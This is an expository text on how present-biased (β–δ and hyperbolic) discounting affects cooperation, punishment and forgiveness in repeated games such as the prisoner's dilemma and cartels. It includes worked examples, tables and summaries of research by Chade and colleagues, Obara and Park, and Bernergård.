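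| β | Lowest δ that supports cooperation | Expected further rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.625 | 1.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 10 |

With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, later cooperation is worth 2.4, well above the immediate gain of 1 from defecting. If δ falls to 0.6, later cooperation is worth only 0.9, so the player defects, although an exponential player with the same δ would cooperate.

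One round before the game starts, this player would still want to cooperate throughout. The gain from defecting and the losses that follow are both still in the future, so β reduces them equally, and the losses are worth 1.5 times the gain. The preference reverses when the first round arrives. With β = 0.6, this happens whenever δ is between 0.5 and 0.625.

Present bias also increases the δ a player needs to cooperate when it doubts its partner. If the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect, cooperating is at least as good as defecting only when βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2. At β = 0.6, this requires a δ of at least about 0.77, compared with 0.67 for an exponential player.

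### The effective discount factor

An exponential player with a suitably lower discount factor would make the same choice against grim trigger. To find that factor, σ, compare how the two players value a payoff of 1 in every round. The β–δ player values it at

1 + βδ/(1 − δ) = (1 − δ + βδ)/(1 − δ),

and an exponential player with factor σ values it at 1/(1 − σ). Setting these equal gives

σ = βδ/(1 − δ + βδ).

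The effective discount factor σ satisfies σ/(1 − σ) = βδ/(1 − δ), so the grim-trigger condition becomes σ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for exponential players. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, σ is about 0.71.

The two players value constant payoff streams equally but can value changing ones differently. With these parameters, the β–δ player gives the next round a weight of 0.48, while the exponential player with σ = 0.71 gives it 0.71. Ten rounds away, the β–δ player's weight is larger, at 0.064 compared with 0.031. These differences in weighting affect which agreements the β–δ player will keep.

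### Two discount factors in one game

Chade and colleagues extended Strotz–Pollak equilibrium from one agent to several players in a repeated game. In this equilibrium, no player can gain after any history by changing only their current move, with their own later strategy and the other players' strategies held fixed. They assumed that all players have the same β and δ, see every past move and do not choose their own moves at random.

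It helps to multiply all values by 1 − σ, so that a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1. The value of a path that starts now is then

(1 − σ) × current payoff + σ × continuation payoff.

The continuation payoff is the value of everything from the next round on. Because β applies equally to all later payoffs, the continuation payoff depends on δ alone:

(1 − δ) × next round's payoff + δ × continuation payoff after that.

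A player can therefore value the same path differently depending on whether it starts now or next round. Suppose player 1 defects on player 2 once, after which both cooperate forever. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, player 2 values this path at 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 if it starts next round. If it starts now, the value is 0.29 × (−1) + 0.71 × 1, or about 0.41, because the immediate loss gets more weight.

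Under exponential discounting, the payoffs that players can reach from now on are the same as those they can reach from the next round on. Economists can find them by repeatedly testing one set of payoffs, a method due to Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti. Chade and colleagues adapted it to present bias by splitting it into two steps:

1. Find the continuation payoffs. Begin with a candidate set of payoff pairs, one payoff for each player. A pair passes if some current moves, followed by pairs from the set, produce it with the weights 1 − δ and δ. In addition, no player may gain by making a different move now, judged with the weights 1 − σ and σ. The largest set that exactly reproduces itself under this test is the set of continuation payoffs.
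2. Find the equilibrium payoffs. Take the same moves and continuation payoffs, but combine them with the weights 1 − σ and σ.

In the running game, mutual cooperation followed by (1, 1) produces the pair (1, 1) if any defection is followed by (0, 0). A player gets 1 by cooperating and 2(1 − σ) by defecting, so cooperation passes the test only if σ ≥ 1/2. Mutual defection followed by (0, 0) produces (0, 0), and neither player can gain by cooperating alone. These two pairs are enough to describe grim trigger, but the full set also includes unequal agreements.

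### A deviation that pays only when planned in advance

Under exponential discounting, if no player can gain by changing a single move, none can gain by changing more than one. Economists call this the one-shot deviation principle. It fails under present bias, as Chade and colleagues showed with an example in the running game. They set β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7, which makes σ = 2/3, and considered the following path.

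| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 2's payoff | Its payoff if it cooperates in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates | Defects | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | −1 | 1 |
| 3 onwards | Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 | 1 |

The players respond to any departure from this path by defecting forever, unless the departure is player 2 cooperating in round 1. In that case they skip player 2's turn to be exploited and both cooperate from then on. The last column shows the result.

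If player 2 cooperates in round 1, it gives up 1 in that round and gains 2 in the next. In round 1, it values the later gain at 2βδ = 4/7, which is less than 1, so it defects as the strategy requires. In round 0, the sacrifice is also in the future, and the gain is worth 2δ = 12/7 times as much as the sacrifice. Player 2 would therefore like its round-1 self to cooperate, which would raise its scaled payoff from about 1.27 to 1.33.

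The strategies are still a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, because player 2 cannot control its next self and correctly expects it to defect. They are not a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires that no player could gain by changing its whole remaining strategy after any history. Chade and colleagues judge that gain by the player's preferences at that point in the game.

The single-move test also rules out any finite series of deviations in which every self that deviates gains, as Obara and Park (2015) note in *Repeated Games with General Discounting*. The test does not rule out Player 2's plan, because the self in round 1 would lose by carrying it out.

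### Why the worst threat removes the conflict

Player 2's selves disagree because the strategy rewards a deviation. Player 2's continuation payoff is 1 if it cooperates in round 1, but only 5/7 if it defects as it is supposed to. If the players instead responded to this deviation as they do to the others, by defecting forever, player 2 would lose some payoff immediately and all of it afterwards, so neither self would want to cooperate in round 1. The path would stay the same, because nobody deviates in equilibrium.

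Chade and colleagues proved that if a deviation never improves the deviating player's continuation payoff, every Strotz–Pollak equilibrium is also subgame perfect. Any gain from deviating must then come in the round of the deviation. The self who acts in that round gives the gain more weight, relative to later payoffs, than any earlier self does, so a gain that doesn't tempt that self can't tempt an earlier one.

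For each player in a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, some equilibrium continuation is the worst. The others can threaten to switch to it whenever that player deviates. This threat is at least as harsh as the one in the original equilibrium, so it deters every deviation that the original deterred. Every path of play that a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium can produce is therefore also the path of some subgame perfect equilibrium.

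In the earlier problem with states A and B, the agent faced its later selves alone, and the environment fixed what happened after it lingered or travelled. In a repeated game, much of what follows a player's move depends on how the other players respond, and they can choose responses that make the player's present and later selves agree on what to do.

A player in such an equilibrium would therefore gain nothing by restricting its own later moves if the others' strategies stayed the same. A commitment that the others can see might still help by changing what they do. Two players with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.6 cannot sustain cooperation in the running game, but before the first round both would welcome an enforceable agreement to cooperate.

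The argument depends on β being below 1. If β is above 1, players give extra weight to the future, and an earlier self may favour a deviation that the acting self rejects, even when every deviation triggers the worst threat.

### Why a higher δ may not make up for a lower β

Players with different β and δ can have the same effective discount factor, σ, and so face the same test when choosing a current move, given the same continuation payoffs. Chade and colleagues proved that the set of equilibrium payoffs nevertheless shrinks or stays the same when β falls and δ rises just enough to keep σ constant. In this and the following comparisons, players can base their moves on a random signal that everyone sees, such as a coin toss.

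A higher δ gives more weight to continuation payoffs, but that extra weight leaves fewer of them available to promise or threaten. For example, suppose σ = 2/3 and an unequal agreement in the running game has player 1 defect while player 2 cooperates. Player 2 could get 0 by defecting, so it accepts a payoff of −1 now only if its continuation payoff is at least 1/2 (−1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0).

One round before it starts, player 2 values the same agreement at −(1 − δ) + δ/2. This is 0 when β = 1 and δ = 2/3, but about 0.29 when β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7. The earlier self gives the immediate loss less weight than the self who must accept it, so an agreement that is barely acceptable at the start is more attractive one round earlier. Player 2's larger share leaves less for player 1.

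| β | δ | σ | Most that player 1 can get from next round on | Most that player 1 can get from now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.857 | 0.667 | 1.36 | 1.5 |

In this game, the smaller range of continuation payoffs doesn't reduce what the players can achieve from now on. Once σ reaches 1/2, they can sustain every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them at least 0, whatever β is. Present bias therefore affects the game's equilibrium payoffs only by lowering σ. In other games, players may need one of the missing continuation payoffs as a threat or reward.

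### When greater patience makes punishment milder

Chade and colleagues proved that raising β or δ alone never shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs, provided that the minmax payoffs are also what the players get in some equilibrium of the one-round game. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. In the running game, the minmax payoff is 0, which is also what both players get from mutual defection, the one-round equilibrium.

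The second example shows how the result can fail. Player 1 gets 1 in every equilibrium, so only player 2's payoff varies. The one-round game has two equilibria, which give player 2 payoffs of 1 and 2/11 (about 0.18). Another outcome gives player 2 −1, but player 2 can get 0 in that round by switching to a different action. Player 2's minmax payoff is 0.

Let δ = 0.7 and β = 11/21, which makes σ = 0.55. To give player 2 as little as possible from now on, the players use the outcome worth −1 and then play the equilibrium worth 1 forever. If player 2 goes along, it gets 0.45 × (−1) + 0.55 × 1 = 0.1. If it switches, it gets 0 now and its worst continuation payoff, 2/11, afterwards. That is also worth 0.55 × 2/11 = 0.1, so player 2 has no reason to switch.

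The players can't use the same harsh opening to push the continuation payoff below 2/11. Player 2 accepts −1 only if its later payoff is at least 9/11, since otherwise its total would be below 0. Valued from the previous round, such a path is worth at least 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 9/11, or about 0.27, which is above 2/11. Player 2's worst payoff is therefore 0.1 from the current round on, but 2/11, or about 0.18, from the next round on.

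Raising β to 12/21 increases σ to 4/7. Player 2's worst continuation payoff is still 2/11, but a switch is now worth 4/7 × 2/11 = 8/77, or about 0.104. The others must give player 2 at least this much, so its worst equilibrium payoff rises from 1/10 to 8/77 and the payoff set shrinks.

In this example, a deviating player gets little now and more later, so putting more weight on later payoffs makes deviating more attractive. Raising δ alone can therefore also shrink the payoff set. In the running game, more weight on later payoffs cannot make deviating more attractive, because a player facing permanent defection gets 0 both now and later.

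The lost payoffs can be Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative would make one player better off without harming the other. In a related game, Chade and colleagues found such an agreement, which gives about 1.08 to player 1 and 0.1 to player 2. The players can sustain it at β = 11/21 but not at β = 12/21, because player 2 would then get 8/77 (about 0.104) by deviating, which is more than 0.1.

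### Comparing β–δ players with exponential ones

Exponential players can sustain any payoffs that β–δ players with the same σ can. This upper bound is the constant-σ comparison with β raised to 1. It also shows that, in the running game, no strategy can sustain cooperation at a lower σ than grim trigger can when both players have the same β and δ. Exponential players with a discount factor below 1/2 cannot cooperate in that game under any strategy, because each round of cooperation would require larger later rewards than the game can provide. Therefore, β–δ players with σ below 1/2 cannot cooperate either.

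Chade and colleagues found that, in a class of symmetric prisoner's dilemmas, β–δ players can sustain at least as much cooperation as exponential players with discount factor βδ. One might expect this because the exponential player's weights of 1, βδ, (βδ)² and so on never exceed the β–δ player's weights of 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. Even in these games, this lower bound can be uninformative. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, the exponential factor is 0.48, which is too low for cooperation in the running game, although the β–δ players can cooperate.

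The bound fails in other games. In the example that Chade and colleagues give, both players have a minmax payoff of 0. Exponential players with a factor of 1/2 can hold both to exactly 0 by following this path:

| Round | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 onwards | 1 | 1 |

Player 2 gets 0 in round 0, so its continuation payoff must also be 0 for the total to be 0. Viewed from round 0, its loss in round 1 must therefore exactly cancel its later gains. When round 1 arrives, a present-biased player gives that loss more weight, so the path is worth less than 0 and the player deviates. Offering it more to prevent this would raise its total payoff, viewed from round 0, above 0.

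Present-biased players cannot hold both payoffs to 0 in this game, however slight their bias (β close to 1) and however great their long-run patience (high δ).

### Cooperating less instead of not at all

In the running game, players either cooperate fully or not at all. Many real partners can instead choose how much effort to make or how far to hold back from competing. Obara and Park studied symmetric games of this kind, such as firms choosing how much to produce, for a class of discount functions that includes the hyperbola. They considered equilibria in which everyone always acts alike.

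They found that the best equilibrium keeps cooperation at the same level in every round, even under time-inconsistent discounting. Players can sustain the highest level of cooperation that appears in any equilibrium by repeating it forever. Their future is then at least as good as it was in that equilibrium, and they can use the same threat, so nobody has a new reason to deviate.

To check a constant level of cooperation, it is enough to know the total weight that a player gives to later rounds relative to the present one:

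S = d(1) + d(2) + d(3) + …

For β–δ players, S = βδ/(1 − δ). If the threat is a permanent return to the one-round equilibrium, players can sustain cooperation when the immediate gain from deviating is at most S times the loss in each later round. The shape of the discount function affects this comparison only through S.

Suppose two partners each choose an effort a, which costs the person making it a²/2 and produces a benefit of a for each partner. In a single round, each would choose an effort of 1 and get 1.5. Both would do best by choosing 2, which gives each of them 2. At a common effort a above 1, a partner gains (a − 1)²/2 by dropping to 1. If both then stay at 1, it loses (a − 1)(3 − a)/2 in each later round. They can sustain any effort up to

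(1 + 3S)/(1 + S),

though they would not want more than 2.

| β, with δ = 0.6 | S | Highest useful effort they can sustain | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.26 | 1.73 |

At β = 0.6, these partners lose almost nothing to present bias, while cooperation is impossible in the running game with the same β and δ. Obara and Park show that players in their class of games can always do at least slightly better than the one-round equilibrium. A small increase in cooperation creates a temptation to deviate proportional to the square of the increase, but a deviator would lose a benefit proportional to the increase itself. For small enough increases, the lost benefit is larger.

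### Folk theorems for present-biased players

A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff. With more than two players, most versions add a condition on the game. Many of the outcomes players can sustain are poor, and the theorem doesn't predict which one they will reach.

Chade and colleagues could not derive a folk theorem for β–δ discounting from the one for exponential discounting, because there is no general lower bound of the kind described above. But they note that the strategies Fudenberg and Maskin used in 1986 to prove the exponential version still work when β and δ both approach 1.

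Bernergård (2019), in *Self-control problems and the folk theorem*, proved a version of the folk theorem for any discount function in which the ratio of each weight to the one before it rises with delay. Because he assumed no particular formula, he had no single parameter such as δ to measure patience. He instead called players patient when the sum of their discount weights is large.

How patience is measured matters for players with a lasting present bias. In *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players*, an earlier version of the work, Bernergård (2011) also measured patience by the discount factor between the current round and the next. When that factor is close to 1, the factors between later rounds must be too, so S, the sum of the weights on future rounds, is large. But S can also be large when that factor is well below 1. A player with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 gives the next round a weight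 of just under 0.5, yet S is 49.5. A theorem based on S therefore covers players whose β stays well below 1, as long as δ is high enough.

Bernergård's theorem applies both to time-inconsistent players, who follow their current preferences in each round, and to time-consistent players, who keep the preferences they had at the start. Grim trigger in the running game shows how S can cover both. A time-inconsistent player has the same S in every round, so S ≥ 1 is enough throughout. For a time-consistent player, the value of later rounds relative to the current one never falls as the game goes on, because the ratios between successive weights rise with delay. If S is at least 1 in the first round, it therefore stays at least 1.

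The two types can differ when S starts below 1. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.6, S starts at 0.9. For time-consistent players it rises to 1.5 from the second round on, so they can defect once and then cooperate forever. For time-inconsistent players it stays at 0.9 in every round, so they never cooperate.

*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Time-Dependent Discounting* (Kim and Li, 2022) later used a stricter notion of patience, in which the discount factors at all stages approach 1 together. For β–δ players, this means that β must approach 1 as well. For games in which players see each other's moves, Kim and Li construct equilibrium strategies directly, and this construction extends to time-inconsistent players. For games in which players see only a shared signal of what happened, the proof relies on repeatedly testing payoff sets. Kim and Li warn that this method may not extend to time-inconsistent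 players, because greater patience does not always enlarge the payoff set.

These theorems apply to general strategies. Obara and Park find that if β–δ players with β below 1 must all act alike, including while punishing someone, the payoff under the harshest punishment stays above the minmax payoff even as δ approaches 1.

Players may also differ in how present-biased they are. Prokopovych's doctoral thesis, *Essays On Repeated Games* (2005), proves folk theorems for this case and is the source of some of the results of Chade and colleagues. In the running game with δ = 0.7, suppose player 1 has β = 0.4 and player 2 has no present bias. Their values of S are 0.93 and 2.33, so player 1 would defect against grim trigger.

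They can still cooperate if player 2 accepts a smaller share. Suppose a public random signal lets player 1 defect without punishment in one round out of 14 on average, while player 2 cooperates in every round. After any other defection, both players defect forever. Player 1 expects an average payoff of 15/14 in each later round, and player 2 expects 6/7. Player 1 would gain 1 by defecting out of turn and lose 0.93 × 15/14 = 1, so it is just willing to cooperate. Player 2 would gain 1 by defecting and lose 2.33 × 6/7 = 2, so it is willing to cooperate even in the rounds when player 1 defects.

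## Forgiving and permanent punishment under present bias

Under grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation permanently. A forgiving partner punishes for a while and then cooperates again. Present bias weakens both threats, but it weakens the threat of a short punishment most, because the discounted losses from a few rounds may not outweigh an immediate gain.

### Tit-for-tat

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before. Suppose that a player defects once against such a partner in the running game and then makes peace by cooperating again. It gets 2, then −1, then 1 in every later round, instead of 1 throughout. It gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so tit-for-tat deters this plan only when

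2βδ ≥ 1, or βδ ≥ 1/2.

With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, βδ is 0.48 and the loss under tit-for-tat is worth 0.96, so the player prefers to defect. The same player would value the loss under grim trigger at 2.4, and an exponential player with δ = 0.8 would value the loss under tit-for-tat at 1.6. A higher δ has little effect on the weight of a punishment that comes in the next round. If β is below 1/2, tit-for-tat fails for every δ, but grim trigger works for any β above zero if δ is high enough.

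In the running game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner therefore means giving up 1 now to get 2 next round, whatever the player does in other rounds. If today's self thinks this isn't worth it, tomorrow's self will too, so a plan to start cooperating later may never be carried out (a later section covers this kind of postponement). A sophisticated player who expects its later selves to defect gets 2 now and nothing afterwards, even though it presently values cooperating throughout at 3.4.

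The player could escape this by following a personal rule never to cooperate again once it has defected, which would punish defection permanently even though its partner does not. The player then loses 2.4 by defecting instead of 0.96, so each self cooperates. The rule is also self-enforcing, because cooperating once more after a defection would mean giving up 1 to regain only 0.96.

### How many rounds of punishment are enough

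Partners can also respond to a defection by both defecting for T rounds and then cooperating again. The defector loses 1 in each of those rounds, which is worth

βδ + βδ² + … + βδ^T = βδ(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ).

To deter defection, the discounted weights of the punished rounds must sum to at least 1. Each round's weight is less than β, even when δ is close to 1, so the punishment must last more than 1/β rounds.

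| β | Tit-for-tat, δ = 0.8 | Rounds of mutual defection needed, δ = 0.8 | Tit-for-tat, δ = 0.95 | Rounds of mutual defection needed, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deters | 2 | deters | 2 |
| 0.6 | fails | 3 | deters | 2 |
| 0.4 | fails | 5 | fails | 3 |
| 0.3 | fails | 9 | fails | 4 |
| 0.2 | fails | no number is enough | fails | 6 |

Forgiveness is still possible for most of these players, but only after a longer punishment. The required length of punishment rises sharply as β approaches the point at which even grim trigger fails, which is 0.25 when δ = 0.8.

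### Comparing strategies

*Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* (2025) uses theory and simulations to compare forgiving and punitive strategies under β–δ discounting. The forgiving strategies are tit-for-tat, more forgiving versions of it, and win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last move if that move did well and switches otherwise. The study found that present bias makes these strategies harder to sustain in equilibrium but does not significantly affect the likelihood of sustaining cooperation with punitive strategies such as grim trigger.

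In the running game, a tit-for-tat player that overlooks each defection with probability q reduces its partner's expected loss from defecting from 2βδ to 2(1 − q)βδ. An exponential player with δ = 0.8 will still cooperate if its partner overlooks up to 37.5% of defections. With β = 0.7 and the same δ, the limit is about 11%.

Win-stay, lose-shift is weaker still. After one player defects, the victim switches to defection and the defector, having done well, defects again. Both then get 0, so both switch back to cooperation. The only punishment is that one round of mutual defection, which lowers the defector's discounted payoff by βδ. This is always less than the gain of 1 from defecting, so the strategy cannot deter defection in the running game even without present bias. It can when cooperation is more valuable. The table adds a game in which cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff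 by 1 but raises the other player's by 3, so mutual cooperation gives each player 2.

| Partner's strategy | Lowest β that deters defection, running game, δ = 0.8 | Lowest β when cooperation gives 3, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | none | 0.63 |
| Tit-for-tat, overlooking one defection in four | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Grim trigger | 0.25 | 0.13 |

How much present bias appears to matter for grim trigger depends on which players we consider. Suppose β is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and δ from 0.8 to 1. In the running game, grim trigger then deters 88% of players from defecting and tit-for-tat deters 44%, whereas both would deter everyone without present bias. If δ instead ranges from 0 to 1, grim trigger deters 31% and tit-for-tat 15%, compared with 50% for each without present bias. Grim trigger is much more robust to present bias than tit-for-tat,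 but it also fails when the bias is strong enough.

Cooperation is still possible for patient players. Bernergård's folk theorem does not restrict which punishments they can use, and if tit-for-tat fails to deter a player with β = 0.4, a longer punishment still can.

### Why the harshest punishments may not forgive fully

Present bias also changes the harshest punishment partners can use. Obara and Park call a punishment forgiving if payoffs never fall as it proceeds. In the symmetric games they study, the harshest punishment for exponential players can always be one very bad round followed by a return to the best cooperation they can sustain. For β–δ players, it can also be one bad round followed by a constant payoff, but the bad round may have to be milder and the later payoff lower.

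The reason is again that a loss gets more weight once it is immediate. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, a player who must accept the bad round now gives it a weight of 0.29 and everything later a weight of 0.71. For a player deciding one round earlier whether to defect, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If the payoff in the bad round rises by 0.1, the other players can lower every later payoff by about 0.042 without making the punishment harder to accept. For the player considering a defection, this changes the value of the punishment by 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.042, or about −0.013, which makes the threat slightly harsher. This calculation leaves out any change in what a player could gain by refusing to take part.

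If present bias fades over several rounds instead of disappearing after one, the harshest punishment may not be a forgiving path. Obara and Park give an example in which payoffs under the harshest punishment rise, gradually decline and then jump up again, and this cycle repeats indefinitely.

### Hyperbolic weights

Under hyperbolic discounting, T rounds of mutual defection cost the defector

1/(1 + k) + 1/(1 + 2k) + … + 1/(1 + Tk).

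With k = 1, two rounds of punishment are too few to deter a gain of 1, as in the earlier example with an unknown hazard. Three are enough, because the weights add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.08. With k = 3, the weights begin 1/4, 1/7 and 1/10, and their sum takes seventeen rounds to reach 1.

| k | Rounds of mutual defection needed to deter a gain of 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 43 |
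| 5 | 111 |

The number of punishment rounds needed to deter defection grows roughly exponentially with both k and the size of the temptation, because the total discounted loss from punishment grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. At k = 1, deterring a gain of 2 takes 10 rounds, a gain of 3 takes 30, and a gain of 10 takes 33,616. Tit-for-tat reduces the defector's discounted payoff by 2/(1 + k), so it works only when k is at most 1.

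The sum of the weights has no upper limit, though, so endless punishment deters any finite gain. Standard theory does not cover this case, since Obara and Park assume a finite sum.

A known risk that the relationship will end limits the total weight a player gives future rounds, as ordinary impatience does. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, a player with k = 1 gives the next round a weight of 0.9/2, the one after 0.81/3, and so on. These weights sum to 1.56, so permanent punishment can't deter a gain larger than that. Even with a 1% chance of ending, the sum is only 3.65.

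### A known last round

A fixed final round causes a different problem, which doesn't depend on how the players discount. Nobody can punish a last-round defection, so both players defect in that round. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning continues back to the first round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that an infinite horizon has no last round from which this argument can start.

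Some theories still allow cooperation. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) assumes that each player follows grim trigger with the same probability at every point, instead of optimising separately in each round. Full cooperation can then be stable if the loss from punishment, weighted by the horizon, offsets the temptation to defect. A defection in round t of an H-round game leaves only H − t rounds for punishment. A player with k = 3 needs seventeen rounds of punishment to deter it, so in a 20-round game the punishment would be long enough only if it defected in one of the first three rounds.

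Discounting also matters when one player is certain to follow grim trigger to the end. A sophisticated player facing that partner defects in the last round. In the round before, defecting is worth 2. Cooperating is worth 1 + 2βδ, because the player gets 1 now and 2 by defecting in the last round. For an exponential player with δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.6, so the player cooperates until the last round.

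With β = 0.6, the comparison is 1.96 against 2, so the player defects one round early. The previous self foresees this and faces the same comparison, as does every earlier self, so the player defects in the first round, however long the game is. Cooperation requires βδ ≥ 1/2, the same condition as for tit-for-tat, so a known end removes the advantage of grim trigger. Without a known end, this player can cooperate because each self can expect the next one to cooperate.

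### Mistakes and the case for forgiveness

So far, players have punished only deliberate defections, and in equilibrium nobody defects. If players sometimes make mistakes, punishments happen even when everyone intends to cooperate. Suppose each player in the running game accidentally defects in 5% of the rounds in which it means to cooperate. The chance that neither defects by accident in a given round is 0.95² = 90.25%. Two grim-trigger players then have a 36% chance of still cooperating after ten rounds and a 13% chance after twenty.

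*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compared grim trigger with limited retaliation in games where players can revise their planned actions until a deadline. When players made occasional mistakes, limited retaliation helped them recover and obtain high payoffs. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) found a related weakness of grim trigger in populations where successful strategies spread. It proved that when players are very patient and mistakes are rare, there is a rival strategy against which grim trigger takes over only if almost everyone already uses it. Both results show what players lose when they lengthen a punishment to make up for present bias, although neither result concerns present bias itself.

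In the running game, a deliberate defection raises the chance of punishment from 9.75% to 100%. The table shows the shortest punishment that deters defection when δ = 0.8, and the resulting long-run share of rounds that the players spend outside punishment. If the punishment lasts T rounds, this share is 1/(1 + 0.0975T).

| β | Rounds of mutual defection needed with mistakes | Long-run share of rounds outside punishment |
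|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 14 | 42% |

When players can make mistakes, deterring the player with β = 0.6 takes four rounds of punishment instead of three. A mistake would probably have interrupted cooperation at some point anyway, so a defector has less to lose. Below a β of about 0.39, even permanent punishment does not deter defection.

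When players make mistakes, it is better to forgive quickly, but the more present-biased they are, the longer punishment must last to deter deliberate defection. Each mistake then triggers a longer punishment, which lowers the players' payoffs even if nobody ever tries to cheat.

### Cartels that cannot see who cheated

A cartel faces this conflict when its members can't observe each other's output. Cheng, McDonald and Ye (2023), in *Cartelization under present bias and imperfect public signals*, study firms that see only a market price, which depends on total output and random changes in demand. A low price may mean that a firm has secretly produced more than agreed, or that demand was weak. The firms agree to start a price war if the market price falls below a trigger price. During the price war, they engage in Cournot competition, in which each firm produces the output that maximises its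 own profit given what the others produce. After a fixed number of periods, they resume the cartel.

An earlier version, by Ye, Cheng and McDonald (2017), in *Cartel Trigger Price Strategies and Time Inconsistency*, sets out the calculation. Let F be the chance that the price falls below the trigger, π the expected profit per period under the cartel, and π_C the profit in a price war lasting T − 1 periods. A firm values the agreement at

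W = π + β[(1 − F)δV + F(π_C(δ + … + δ^(T−1)) + δ^T V)],

where V is the value of the same agreement with β = 1. Restricting output lowers a firm's profit immediately, compared with what it could earn by producing more. In return it reduces the chance of a price war, but that benefit comes later and β marks it down.

As β falls, the cartel lets each firm produce more, which lowers the price and reduces the temptation to cheat. It also makes price wars longer. The best trigger price falls in proportion to the cartel price, so the chance of a price war does not change. By contrast, in Porter's earlier model, which uses exponential discounting, the best cartel output does not depend on δ.

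If β is below a threshold, the cartel collapses into permanent Cournot competition. The threshold is lower when δ is higher. In a numerical example with two firms and δ = 0.93, Ye and colleagues calculate a threshold of 0.359. Each firm would produce 0.5 units if the two could maximise their joint profit, and 0.67 under Cournot competition. The threshold applies to cartels that punish only by returning to Cournot competition, and a harsher punishment might sustain collusion between firms with a lower β.

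In the same example, each period of cooperation has a 39.66% chance of starting a price war even though no firm cheats. This figure depends on the researchers' choice to set the trigger price equal to the cartel price. Under the demand distribution they assumed, any ratio of the two prices satisfies their condition for the best ratio. At that rate of price wars, firms cooperate in about 72% of periods if each war lasts one period, but in only 34% if each lasts five.

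## Whether present-biased players carry out costly punishments

Punishing a cheat requires no sacrifice in the last section's price wars, because each firm still produces its own most profitable output. The same is true of mutual defection in the running game, so a player carries out that threat no matter how little it values the future.

Other punishments cost the punisher something. A firm may have to flood the market and sell at a loss, or a cheated partner may have to pay for a lawsuit. The cost comes immediately, but the benefit, a partner who cooperates again, comes later. A present-biased player may therefore sincerely intend to punish and then fail to do so.

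### A threat the player intends and then abandons

Suppose a partner has defected in the running game and will cooperate again only if the victim imposes a penalty. If the victim imposes it, the victim loses 3 and then gets 1 in every later round. If the victim doesn't, both players defect from then on and get 0.

Suppose punishing costs a player 3 and brings it a benefit of 1 in every later round, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8. While the punishment is still in the future, β reduces the cost and the benefits equally, so only δ matters. Measured in the round when the punishment is due, the benefits are worth δ/(1 − δ) = 4, which is more than the cost, so the player intends to punish. When that round arrives, the player feels the cost in full but values the benefits at only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so it does not punish.

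The player likewise abandons any threat that costs between βδ/(1 − δ) and δ/(1 − δ). A higher δ raises both limits and widens the range between them. If δ were at least 5/6, the player would carry out a penalty that costs 3, but at δ = 0.95 it would still abandon threats that cost between 11.4 and 19.

A partner who knows the player's β will not be deterred by such a threat. Nor can the threat be part of a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, because the self who has to pay gains by refusing. (The next section covers players who wrongly believe they would pay.)

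### Binding the punishment or delaying its cost

The player can ensure that it carries out its threat by binding itself in advance. One round before the penalty is due, it values the cost of punishing at 3 × 0.48 = 1.44 and the later cooperation at 1.92. It would therefore give up as much as 0.48 to make the penalty automatic, for instance by signing a contract that obliges it to sue. If it signs before anyone has defected, and the partner knows about the contract, it may never have to bear the cost of punishing. A secret contract would make the player punish but would not deter the partner.

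Bernergård's time-consistent players, who keep the preferences they had at the start, are bound in a similar way. In the example, such a player would impose the penalty in any round after the first, since both the cost and the benefits were in the future when the game began. A time-inconsistent player would refuse in every round. Without a commitment, it would impose the penalty only if its weights on later rounds added up to at least 3.

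Delaying the cost can also get the player to punish. Suppose it decides on the penalty now, bears the cost next round and enjoys cooperation from next round on. It then values the cost at 1.44 and the benefits at 2.4, so it punishes. It would still punish if cooperation took an extra round to resume, which would reduce the benefits to 1.92. But the player must be unable to back out. Otherwise, next round it would compare an immediate cost of 3 with later benefits of 2.4 and refuse to bear the cost.

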